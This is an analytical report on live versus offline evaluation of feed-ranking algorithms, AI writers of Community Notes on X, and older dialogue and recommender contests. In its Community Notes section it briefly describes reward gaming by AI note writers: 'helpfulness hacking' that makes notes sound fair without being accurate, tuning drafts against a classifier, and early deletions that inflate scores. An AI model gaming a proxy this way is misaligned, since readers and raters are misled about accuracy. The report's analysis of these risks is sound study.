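Affective polarisation is the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other. Participants rated both parties' voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and said how comfortable they were having friends from each. Stray and colleagues combined the answers into an index. Across the five algorithms, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. The standard error was 0.012, so the true fall could plausibly be between 0.003 and 0.05.

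The average gap on the 100-point scale was about 40 points, and it shrank by 1.5. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. But the margin of error is also about 1.5 points, and this result on its own narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold.

About half of the change seems to have come from people liking their own party less. Treated participants felt slightly warmer towards the other side (0.025 standard deviations) and slightly cooler towards their own (0.028), though neither shift is statistically significant by itself. It's debatable whether liking your own party less counts as progress. That question would matter a lot in a contest that paid entrants to lower the index, because an entrant could do well by filling each user's feed with embarrassing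 stories about the user's own party.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger effect from an earlier browser-extension experiment with 1,256 X users. The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. For one group, it then pushed hostile and antidemocratic posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. That group's feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on the 100-point scale, while those of a group that saw more of these posts cooled by 2.5 degrees. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

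Stray and colleagues see signs of replication when they compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1, but the 1.5 is a change in the gap between the parties, while the 2.1 is a change in warmth towards the other party. If half of the 1.5 came from each side, the comparable figure would be about 0.7.

A smaller effect would make sense, because the Challenge altered much less of what people saw. Its participants averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on their computers across the three sites combined. Participants in the earlier experiment averaged 44 minutes a day on X alone, and the researchers had screened out people who saw almost no politics.

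The Challenge found no significant average effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other side supports it. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

The clearest survey result was that people's experiences on the platforms got worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index. If the algorithms had no effect, a change that large would occur about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 2% for the fall in polarisation. A strict correction for testing ten primary outcomes lowers the threshold to 0.5%, which the fall in user experience would meet but the fall in polarisation would not. That correction may be too strict for polarisation, since reducing it was the main purpose of four of the five algorithms.

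### Time on Facebook, Reddit and X

Stray and colleagues report that the algorithms cut daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. These are changes of roughly 7% to 11%, because baseline use of each site was low. The organisers say they don't know why use rose on X.

These pooled figures appear to describe only the two Jigsaw algorithms. On all three platforms, they match the paper's separate results for those two to within 0.001 minutes. The cause is probably the statistical model, which compares people on the same calendar date who are also the same number of days into treatment. The researchers gave most of the control group a nominal start date in early September, like the Jigsaw groups, so the model had almost nobody to compare with the groups that started in October.

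A simple average of the five algorithms' separate results gives a rise of about 0.13 minutes on X and falls of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit. The survey results came from a different model and don't have this problem.

The paper's title claims less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is partly right. Four of the five algorithms had estimated increases in time on X, two of them statistically significant. But Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute, or about 17%, and the other four had estimated decreases in time on Facebook. The extension couldn't track phone use, so some of these changes may be scrolling that moved between devices.

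### The best result for society and the worst for users

The separate results show why it matters what a contest rewards. Negative numbers are good in the polarisation column but bad in the experience column, and asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | People | Polarisation (standard deviations) | User experience (standard deviations) | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
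| Add News | 1,444 | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |

Add News had the largest estimated fall in polarisation but also the largest fall in user experience. A contest judged on satisfaction would have ranked it last and Diverse Approval first, the reverse of their places on polarisation. The algorithm "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" would have won a contest judged on time spent on X.

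The experience index, though, is based on whether people say they have recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen content they consider "bad for the world". That isn't quite the same as satisfaction. Someone who reads more news about wars and disasters could report more bad content and still be glad to have read it. The trial didn't measure which feed people preferred, so we can't be sure they would have voted against Add News.

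The posts that Add News and Challenging Stereotypes added are a more likely cause of the fall in user experience than the posts they removed. News is often depressing, and few people enjoy having their political assumptions challenged. Stray and colleagues suggest that the two algorithms may have removed posts people valued, but Add News removed nothing, and Diverse Approval, which did replace posts, had the smallest fall of all. The challenge's organisers also admit in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they never really tested and refined the algorithms with users before the trial, so a better-made version of Add News might annoy people less.

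A feed can be made healthier without becoming less pleasant. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation about as much as Add News, with no significant fall in user experience. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment led by William Brady. For eight weeks around the same election, 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky each had one of three feeds. One maximised engagement, another showed the newest posts first, and the third limited the reach of toxic posts and of people who posted constantly. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed.

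Removing abusive content seems to please people more easily than adding news does. Satisfaction scores might therefore work reasonably well for choosing between ways to reduce toxicity, but badly for deciding whether to show people things they would rather not read.

### Why the trial could not rank the algorithms

The table can't be used to rank the algorithms by their effect on polarisation. By the usual sample-size rule, with groups of 1,400 people, a study can reliably detect a difference of about 0.106 standard deviations. The organisers told entrants that groups of 1,500 would be enough to detect effects of 0.1. The largest gap between any two algorithms was 0.033, which would take about 14,400 people per group to detect. The top two differ by 0.002, and separating them would take nearly four million per group.

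The baseline surveys improve this a lot. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes Republicans in August will probably dislike them in January too, and most of the variation in a single survey comes from stable differences like this. Measuring how much each person *changed* removes them. If the two surveys have a correlation of ρ, the number of people needed becomes

n ≈ 15.7 × 2(1 − ρ)/d²

where d is the difference to detect. With a correlation of 0.9, the trial needs only a fifth as many people. With a correlation below 0.5, subtracting the baseline would make things worse, because it would add more noise than it removed.

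If everyone had answered a single survey, the standard error for one algorithm's effect would have been about 0.033. The actual standard errors were 0.017 to 0.019, even though many people skipped the later surveys. The trial could therefore reliably detect a gap of about 0.06 between two algorithms, which is much better than 0.106 but still nearly twice the largest gap it found.

The five estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.015, which is what chance alone would produce if every algorithm worked equally well. So there is no good evidence that Add News beat Diverse Approval on polarisation. The gap between them in user experience is wider (0.058) and probably real. The trial therefore gave better evidence about which algorithm users disliked than about which one did the most good.

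The trial provides only a hint that demoting hostile posts helps, because the two Jigsaw algorithms differed by 0.027, with a standard error of about 0.02. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, an entry in a library of design ideas for platforms, treats Uprank Bridging as a "single null result" and suggests that promoting civil posts may not be enough without also demoting hostile ones. That may be true, but a null result for one algorithm doesn't by itself show that the other works better.

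Pooling the algorithms was a sensible response to all this. It meant testing whether changes of this kind help on average instead of trying to find a winner, and the trial had barely enough people for that test.

### Who took part, and what it cost

More than 250,000 people began the screening survey, and 9,386 of them (3.7%) ended up in the final sample. They had to use Chrome on a computer and do at least 30% of their social media browsing there, which excluded many people who mainly use a phone. In the final sample, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 43% had a college degree.

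The political imbalance probably didn't distort the main result much, because the estimated fall in polarisation was similar for Democrats (0.026) and everyone else (0.032). Other effects differed more by party. The experience index fell by 0.050 among Democrats and 0.015 among others, perhaps because political news was less welcome to people whose candidate had just lost.

News knowledge didn't change on average, but it fell by 0.147 standard deviations among people who weren't Democrats, and the difference between them and Democrats is hard to attribute to chance. The result needs to be replicated, because the test asked people to judge only five headlines per survey and this was one of many subgroup comparisons. Still, a platform planning to use these algorithms should want to know whether they leave some users less well informed.

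The project cost almost $1 million, including more than $400,000 for software, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*. Based on a 2022 study, the organisers had budgeted $20 to get each person to install the extension, but they paid about $50. They started two months late. Because of a bug, the emails about the election survey then went to only a third of participants, and the team discovered the bug the day before the election.

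That comes to about $200,000 per algorithm, and the trial couldn't rank them. The organisers think a well-planned repeat could halve the cost per participant, especially if several studies shared the same group of volunteers. But Chai Research can rank a chatbot from users' votes in about three hours, and outcome trials will remain much slower and more expensive than that. A developer could realistically use them to check only a few finalists rather than every version of a model.

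### Would a whole platform see larger effects?

Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be larger if a platform adopted one of these algorithms for everyone. Their simplest reason is that the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. If half of a participant's scrolling was on a phone, and the effect grows in proportion to exposure, changing the phone feed too would double the effect to about 0.05 standard deviations. This is plausible, but nobody has tested whether the effect grows that way.

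They also argue that less polarised people share less polarising material, which would benefit their friends. An experiment that changes the feeds of scattered individuals can't measure this effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) reports that experiments on social media often find small effects or none, while studies of its spread through whole populations link it to lower trust, more polarisation and more hate crimes. The effect on friends might help explain the difference. The Bluesky experiment is a reason for caution about this argument, since eight weeks of an engagement-based feed didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

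The most important effect of ranking could be on the people who write the posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what everyone can see. If platforms rewarded constructive posts, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more of them.

People who write posts would also have a reason to fake the qualities that the algorithms reward. In the trial, the people who wrote the posts didn't know about the algorithms, so nobody was trying to fool them. If a platform had adopted the discarded nuance detector, people would soon have learned to write longer comments. A full-scale launch would therefore bring back the gaming that the contest had avoided, with millions of writers instead of a few entrants.

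The trial doesn't support the organisers' further claim that the effects of an algorithmic change are "permanent, and potentially compounding". The last survey took place while the algorithms were still running, so it can't show whether the effect lasted after they stopped, and two follow-up surveys are too few to show that it was growing.

### Should anyone adjust political feelings?

Many people would object to a platform deliberately changing how they feel about political parties, even if it made them kinder. The trial's participants gave informed consent, and a university ethics board approved the study. But in the screening question, the researchers said they were trying to "make a better user experience" and didn't mention political attitudes. A platform that made one of these algorithms its default might not ask users for consent.

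It's also not obvious that people should feel warmer towards the other party. Some have good reasons for their hostility, such as a policy that has hurt their family. The formula for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic penalises moral outrage whether or not it is justified, so it could lower the ranking of a post protesting a real injustice. Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether affective polarisation leads to political violence or weaker support for democracy. Their own trial found no effect on support for violence, which makes it harder to justify changing people's feelings without asking them.

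The best argument on the other side is that feeds already influence people. Every ranking favours some posts over others, and a platform that ranks by engagement has made a choice about what people see, even if it never considered politics. Jonathan Stray, who led the Challenge, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University say in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place."

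They responded by building MySky, a Bluesky feed with separate sliders that let users choose how engaging, constructive and political its posts should be. It had more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) says that a post can be constructive by MySky's definition and still express anger or strong disagreement.

Sliders deal with much of the objection about consent for the people who use them. But the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* predicts that most people won't use them, so whoever sets the defaults will still decide what most users see.

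## AI note writers on X: entrants scored on agreement across political lines

The social network X runs a competition for bots that write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under misleading posts. It scores them within hours from users' ratings, whereas the Prosocial Ranking Challenge needed months of surveys to measure its entries' effects on people. The bots get credit only when people who usually disagree with each other approve of their notes. Volunteers, whom X calls contributors, have written and rated these notes since 2021, and in July 2025 X announced that outside developers could enter AI writers too. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, described the plan as "AI helping humans, with humans deciding", according to The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025).

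Bots compete to have their notes displayed and to earn the right to write more, though X offers no prize. Nathan Young's *World's First AI Community Note* (2025) describes an early success by an independent entrant, whose notes drew more than 700,000 views in three weeks.

### How a bot earns the right to write

X admitted the first bot on 2 September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry test, which uses a bot's 50 most recent practice notes. At least 95% must contain working links, and at least 98% must pass an automatic classifier for harassment and abuse. Another classifier, ClaimOpinion, predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the bot's notes must score above the bottom fifth of the notes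 X has shown to the public, and no more than 30% may score as low as the bottom twentieth.

Of the 65 accounts that began this test, 32 later published a note for rating. Only five failed ClaimOpinion. Most of the others either stopped before writing 50 notes or passed but never published any.

After that, human ratings decide how much a bot can write. X calculates its hit rate as

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated not helpful) / all notes that count

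A bot with a 10% hit rate can write 50 notes a day, one at 15% can write 200, and one at 20% can write the maximum of 500. The bot at 10% therefore gains about 5 net shown notes a day, and the one at 20% gains about 100. This twentyfold increase gives developers a strong incentive to learn exactly what raters like. If raters reject eight of a bot's last ten notes that got a verdict, its limit drops to two a day.

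### The bridging formula

Each contributor can rate a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that X fits to these ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept is higher for people who rate all notes generously. The rater factor places each person on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor measures how much a note appeals to one end of that scale. The note intercept is the approval left over after accounting for generosity and viewpoint. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score and shows the note if the score is high enough.

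Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. For simplicity, let the overall mean be 0.2, every rater intercept be 0, and the rater factor be −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters. X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.4.

All 80 left-leaning raters call note A helpful and all 20 right-leaning raters call it unhelpful, so its average rating is 0.8. The formula fits these ratings with a note intercept of 0.3 and a note factor of −0.5:

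- left: 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1
- right: 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0

On both sides, 40% of raters call note B helpful and 60% call it somewhat helpful, for an average of 0.7. Its ratings don't differ by viewpoint, so the note factor is 0 and the intercept is 0.5. X shows only note B, even though note A has the higher average.

The program estimates the rater factors from who has agreed with whom, without any labels for left or right, and the resulting scale lines up closely with politics. It also pulls every note intercept towards zero, so a note needs a good number of ratings to overcome the pull. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to be shown.

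This differs from HUMAINE's reweighting because X doesn't try to make its raters resemble any population. X also uses real people's ratings, whereas the Diverse Approval feed relied on a language model's predictions about each party.

### Bots against human writers

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, published in June 2026, compares bots and humans using X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026. It found 24 active bots. R Street is an American think tank that uses the results to argue against European-style regulation of platforms.

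| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Reached a verdict | 6,391 | 51,248 |
| Shown | 5,673 | 35,118 |
| Shown, as a share of all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Shown, as a share of verdicts | 88.8% | 68.5% |

R Street prefers the last row as a measure of quality, because a good note that nobody has rated shouldn't count as a failure. But this measure leaves out most notes, since only 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes had received a verdict.

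The missing notes also include many that raters had looked at. X has a filter that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines, and R Street counts these as having no verdict. By its figures, about 22,500 AI notes were still waiting for more ratings, but only 7,040 of them had too few. The filter must therefore have held back the other 15,500 or so, nearly half of everything the bots wrote. In a contest about agreement across political lines, these notes are failures, and counting them as such cuts the bots' success rate from 88.8% to about 26%. R Street doesn't give the same breakdown for human notes, so we can't say whether the bots would keep their lead.

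R Street forecasts that 6,193 of the 7,040 neglected notes would be shown if people rated them. At a success rate of 26%, the number would be about 1,800.

The comparison in the table's fourth row is safer because it includes every note, but bots and humans write about different posts. X gives the bots lists of posts that users have asked about or questioned, while volunteers can write about anything, including cryptocurrency spam that few people will rate. Some of the bots' advantage could come from those lists.

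*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared AI and human notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker built a bot that wrote 1,614 notes in three months. X showed 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes on those posts, which reverses R Street's result. But the bot was at a disadvantage because it could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. Where both kinds of note existed, 66% of the human notes came before the bot's. The bot's notes ended up with a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the formula penalises notes with few ratings.

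When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the bot scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Of the head-to-head comparisons by the same rater, 71.0% were ties, 15.8% favoured the bot and 13.2% favoured the human.

Li and Bakker conclude that the bot's notes got better ratings across the political spectrum. That is true of the averages, but the advantage was very uneven. In one version of their statistical model, the bot's lead on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. A lead that small on the right is hardly evidence that the bot's notes appealed to everyone.

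### Half the visible notes

The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May. It described the people behind the bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Growth was much faster than R Street had forecast, as it thought bots might write 10% to 20% of all notes by the middle of 2026.

However, the biggest entrant belongs to X. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, reported in September that their bot, Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of shown notes between 2 and 29 June. The bot runs under several accounts, so Indicator's eight bots probably included some of them.

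X has a conflict of interest because it enters its own bot, Community Writer, in the contest it runs, particularly since it also writes the scoring formula. It has taken some sensible precautions. Community Writer gets its posts through the same public interface as the other bots, must pass the same entry test and has the same daily limits. X has also published its code.

It still has an advantage that outsiders may not be able to copy. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok, the company's language model, trained further on Community Notes data. X's rules forbid developers from using its content to fine-tune a "foundation or frontier model". Independent developers can write better prompts or train a small filter, but they would apparently need X's permission to train a large model in the same way.

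Concentration also means that raters can see the same fault from one popular bot in hundreds of notes a day, whereas thousands of volunteers make different errors. The formula also scores each note separately, so a bot that corrects only one party's false claims could win support from both sides every time and still leave readers with a slanted picture of who lies. Indicator reports that the bots' choice of languages and topics already reflects how their developers set them up.

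Community Writer's lead also does not show which alignment method works best, because Miller and colleagues compare it with all the other bots combined and do not adjust for the bots' costs or for which lists of posts they used. Among notes that had settled, its lead was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037).

X could do much better with data it already has. On a random 10% of posts, Community Writer could submit notes from both of its models, the specially trained Grok and an ordinary one with a longer prompt. Comparing the ratings of those pairs would largely isolate the effect of the extra training, because both notes would be about the same post. However, the models' prompts also differ, and the pairs would include only notes that had passed the bot's filters. Miller and colleagues don't report the result.

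### Writing for the raters

Li and colleagues, several of whom worked at X, named four risks of AI-written notes before the first bot started. Bots could write persuasive notes that are wrong, discourage human writers, make all notes sound the same, or produce more notes than people can rate.

The ClaimOpinion classifier is the easiest thing to tune against, because any developer can use it to score a draft before submitting it. X offers this as a standard step in its interface and has published the code for training the classifier. Li and Bakker used the classifier to filter out weak notes. Community Writer drafts up to three notes with each model and keeps the one that scores highest. Chai Research used the same best-of-N method to lengthen conversations.

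Human raters limit the harm from this kind of tuning, because they can still reject a note that was written to get past ClaimOpinion. But ClaimOpinion was trained on past human ratings, so it is likely to miss the same problems people do. A calm, well-organised note with a wrong date could score well with both.

Once a bot has had at least 100 more notes shown than rejected over 90 days, its developer can also see ratings as they arrive, grouped by the raters' viewpoints. Community Writer checks them every minute and deletes notes that look unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. The deletions save volunteers' time, but they also keep many failures from becoming official rejections, which would inflate a bot's score on R Street's preferred measure. X's own hit rate avoids this inflation by counting deleted notes as submissions.

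Li and colleagues use the term "helpfulness hacking" for the risk that a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well supported but aren't accurate. They also propose training models on the community's feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a note, and the note's predicted intercept would be the reward. That would be much harder to exploit than training on raw approval, since flattering one side would no longer work. But the intercept is still a proxy, and a model could raise it by learning to sound fair.

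Miller and colleagues don't say whether they used this exact method, only that they trained their Grok model on what people had previously found helpful. Their bot has one safeguard that checks evidence rather than style. For posts with pictures or video, a separate model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages and rejects the note if they don't match closely enough.

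In Li and Bakker's data, the bot's notes seemed fairer and better sourced to raters than human notes, but not more accurate. Raters who had reservations about a note were less likely to call the bot's notes biased (15.4% against 22.3% for human notes) or poorly sourced (21.8% against 26.5%). They called the notes incorrect about equally often (24.0% for the bot and 22.6% for humans, a difference that could easily be chance). These are raters' opinions, not fact-checks, but they are what one would expect if tone is easier for bots to improve than accuracy.

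AI note writers make factual errors. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found one note that described a September 2025 event as happening "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and another that called the sitting president a private citizen. Human raters kept both from being shown.

They also declined to approve a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017, when the video was actually new. But contributors can see draft notes, and screenshots of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The false note did damage even though the scoring rule worked, because a live contest has to show its entries to people before it can score them.

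### Fewer notes by humans?

Human writers may lose interest if a bot usually writes a note before they do. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that little is known about why people volunteer as writers when about 90% of notes never appear under a post.

R Street found no sign up to March 2026 that human volunteers were pulling back. They kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while the bots' monthly output grew from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. R Street took this to mean that the bots were adding to human work rather than replacing it.

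Later figures are less reassuring, because they suggest that bots have taken over some work that people used to do. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% between 1 September 2025, just before the first bot arrived, and 20 September 2026. If Community Writer's share was still 52%, everyone else accounted for about 89 notes for every 100 shown a year earlier. Some of those 89 came from other bots, so human writers would have at least 11% fewer notes on display than before. This estimate is rough because the share comes from June and the growth from September.

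Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as purely adding to what people write. Among posts with a shown note, 42% had notes only from AI, and they think this means that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. They may be right, but AI notes crowding out human ones would produce the same pattern. On posts where Community Writer and somebody else both wrote a note that stayed up, Community Writer was first 60% of the time, and a volunteer who finds a decent note has little reason to write another.

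Whether this is a loss depends on which notes people stop writing. Little is lost if volunteers stop identifying the same old shark photo again and again. But 30% of posts with a shown note had no AI proposal, and Miller and colleagues say humans do especially well on fast-moving or subtle topics. If volunteers leave because the easy work has gone, notes on those posts and topics could disappear too. The 29 professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* similarly thought AI note writers could support their work but not replace it. The bots do rely on that work, with Reuters and Snopes among the sources they cite most.

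Raters' time is also limited. In June, 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. Community Writer uses ratings efficiently, since its notes received 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of the notes shown. Large numbers of worse bots would be a bigger problem, which is a good reason for X to tie each bot's daily limit to its results.

### Who does the rating

Everything above depends on the raters, who choose what to rate. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) examined ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that a small group of very active people supplied a disproportionate share of them and were much more politically polarised than contributors in general. When the researchers reran X's published scoring program with different sets of raters, it showed different notes.

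Organised groups can exploit the rating system. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes how a conspiracy account called Shadow of Ezra posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. A note correcting it gained helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The reporters found at least twenty similar appeals from this account and one other.

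*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested such attacks on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. If between 5% and 20% of raters worked together, they could completely suppress the helpful notes they targeted and leave others almost untouched. The attackers don't need a majority, because the formula requires support from both sides and they only have to remove it from one. The simulation covers the basic algorithm. A live platform can add other defences, such as detecting accounts that act together, though the Telegram case shows that these don't always work.

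X partly counters self-selection among raters by alerting a random selection of contributors to notes that need ratings, leaving out the author and anyone who has already rated the note. If a note scored well because a group of friends rated it, or failed because a group of enemies did, ratings from people invited at random should give a different result. The alerts make raters more like contributors as a whole, but they can't make them representative of X's users, because all contributors are volunteers and can ignore an alert.

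A bot's developer could in theory combine both kinds of manipulation by writing notes and organising people to rate them. None of the studies above reports a case of this, but the quota would give developers a reason to try, since a few extra points on the hit rate can let a bot write hundreds more notes a day.

### When agreement and accuracy differ

Agreement between people who usually disagree is good evidence that a note isn't partisan spin. If a note misrepresents a politician, that politician's supporters have a strong reason to check it and vote it down. The results seem to support this. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Those notes date from before the bots, so the figure may not apply to notes that bots write.

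The protection is weaker when an error favors neither political side. If a note gives the wrong year for a photograph of a flood, neither party's supporters have a motive to check it, and both may find it helpful. The re-judging of Chatbot Arena votes suggested that people miss factual errors that a few minutes of searching would reveal. Bots write enough notes for even rare errors to add up. A bot that submitted 500 notes a day, with unnoticed errors in 1% of them, would submit five flawed notes a day.

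Requiring agreement also hides some notes that are true. Before AI writers arrived, ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, sampled widely shared false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024 and found that only 10% got a visible note, after an average delay of 46 hours. Bots have probably reduced the delay, but faster writing can't produce agreement on a subject that divides people. In R Street's data, X showed 15.8% of the bots' notes on politics and 13.2% of those on war, compared with 22.2% of those on celebrities and entertainment. The bots did better than humans on all three subjects, but both did worst on politics and war, where false claims may matter most.

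X could show more notes on divisive subjects by lowering the threshold, and R Street suggests looking for a way to show good notes that the polarisation filter holds back. The risk is that people on one side would come to see Community Notes as an opponent, as many Americans came to see professional fact-checkers. Withholding some true corrections to keep everyone's trust may be a reasonable trade, but readers then can't take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is true.

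Raters sometimes reject an accurate note for a good reason, which is that the post didn't need one. In R Street's study, this was the most common complaint about AI notes, accounting for 50.6% of their unhelpful ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One bot correctly identified where a meme character came from, on a post that was only a joke. Another confirmed that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had said there. R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours rating such notes unnecessary, at a minute and a half per rating.

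R Street partly blames X's interface, which it says lets bots write only about posts they label as misleading. But X's developer documentation also lists a "not misleading" label, so the habit may come more from developers building their bots to look for falsehoods. An offline test of accuracy would have given both of those notes a perfect score. Live raters noticed that they were pointless, and to earn a larger quota a bot has to learn when not to write a note.

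## The same systems scored live and offline

An offline accuracy test would have passed the pointless notes that X's raters rejected, but we can't infer from one such case how often live and offline tests disagree. Few developers can test every version of a system on live users, so they need to know whether an offline test would produce the same winner as a live one. Four older contests were designed to test the same systems in more than one way.

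The table compares their rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Contest | Live measure | Compared with | Systems | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken Dialog Challenge, 2010 | Real callers' success | Researchers' success on set tasks | 3 | 0.5 |
| NewsREEL, 2016 | Readers' clicks | Replayed logs | 3 | 0.5 or 1 |
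| ConvAI2, 2018 | Volunteers' ratings (discarded) | Paid raters' scores | 6 | None |
| DSTC9, 2020 | Length of users' conversations | Paid raters' scores | 11 | 0.94 |

The DSTC9 organisers reported the 0.94, and the first two figures can be calculated from published scores. Those two mean very little on their own, since randomly ordering three systems would give 0.5 or more half the time, so the reasons for the disagreements are more useful.

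### Real callers and recorded clicks

Since 2005, Carnegie Mellon University had run a telephone system that told people in Pittsburgh when their bus was due. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, describes a contest between this system and three newer ones. Speech researchers first called all four to complete set tasks. The three most stable systems then took turns answering the public's calls in July and August.

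In the researchers' calls, System 3 answered correctly 89.4% of the time and System 4 did 74.6% of the time. With real callers, System 4 led 71.9% to 64.6%. Each gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, so the reversal is probably not due to chance.

Speech recognition errors explain much of the difference. In the controlled tests, Systems 3 and 4 both got about 28% of words wrong. With real callers, the error rate rose to 42.5% for System 3 but only 35.7% for System 4, which asked for one piece of information at a time. Black and colleagues suggest that the researchers who called in the controlled tests depended less on this guidance. Those researchers also usually called from quieter places.

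Systems 3 and 4 had another fault that the set tasks didn't reveal. They were wrong about 60% of the time when they told the public that they had no suitable bus to offer, but right every time they told researchers this, in about 19 calls.

The NewsREEL results show that it can be hard to tell whether two tests agree. For *Recommender systems evaluations*, Gebremeskel and de Vries (2016) entered three simple news recommenders in NewsREEL. Recency suggested the articles that people had clicked most recently, GeoRec adjusted those suggestions for the reader's location, and RecencyRandom picked at random from the last 100 articles viewed. The researchers ran all three on live news sites for about three months, then tested them again on recorded traffic.

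In the replay, RecencyRandom's success rate was 29% lower than Recency's. In the live test, its click rate was less than 1% lower than that of one copy of Recency. The researchers had also entered a second, identical copy of Recency from the same computer, and 0.90% of its requests led to a click, against 0.83% for the first copy. That gap was almost as large as the biggest gap between any two entries.

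Gebremeskel and de Vries concluded that the offline order did not carry over to live use. But whether the two tests agree depends on which copy of Recency we count, and so on something other than the algorithm. The live order matches the offline one exactly if we use the second copy's result, while GeoRec moves ahead of Recency if we use the first copy's.

Testing a system against itself like this is called an A/A test, and it is an easy check to run in any live contest. The researchers tested for a significant difference between the copies at the end of each day from the 14th onwards, and found one on 47.4% of those days. Checking every day makes false alarms more likely, but the final difference was also very unlikely to arise by ordinary chance (p = 0.0005). A developer who saw this result for two different algorithms would probably have concluded that one was better.

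The replay also defined success more broadly, counting a suggestion if the reader had viewed or clicked the article at all, whereas the live test counted only clicks on the suggestion itself. And the recorded readers had been choosing from a different system's suggestions. In another paper, Gebremeskel and de Vries (2016) list this among the known problems with offline tests, because a snapshot of past behaviour can't include people's reactions to a new system.

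### Volunteers and paid raters

ConvAI2 was a contest for chatbots that made small talk while playing an assigned character. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports that volunteers talked to the bots on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. Many of the conversations were senseless or offensive. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the bot 5 out of 5, while a sensible conversation about dogs got 4. The organisers had no systematic way to separate the bad conversations from the good ones, so they discarded all the volunteers' results.

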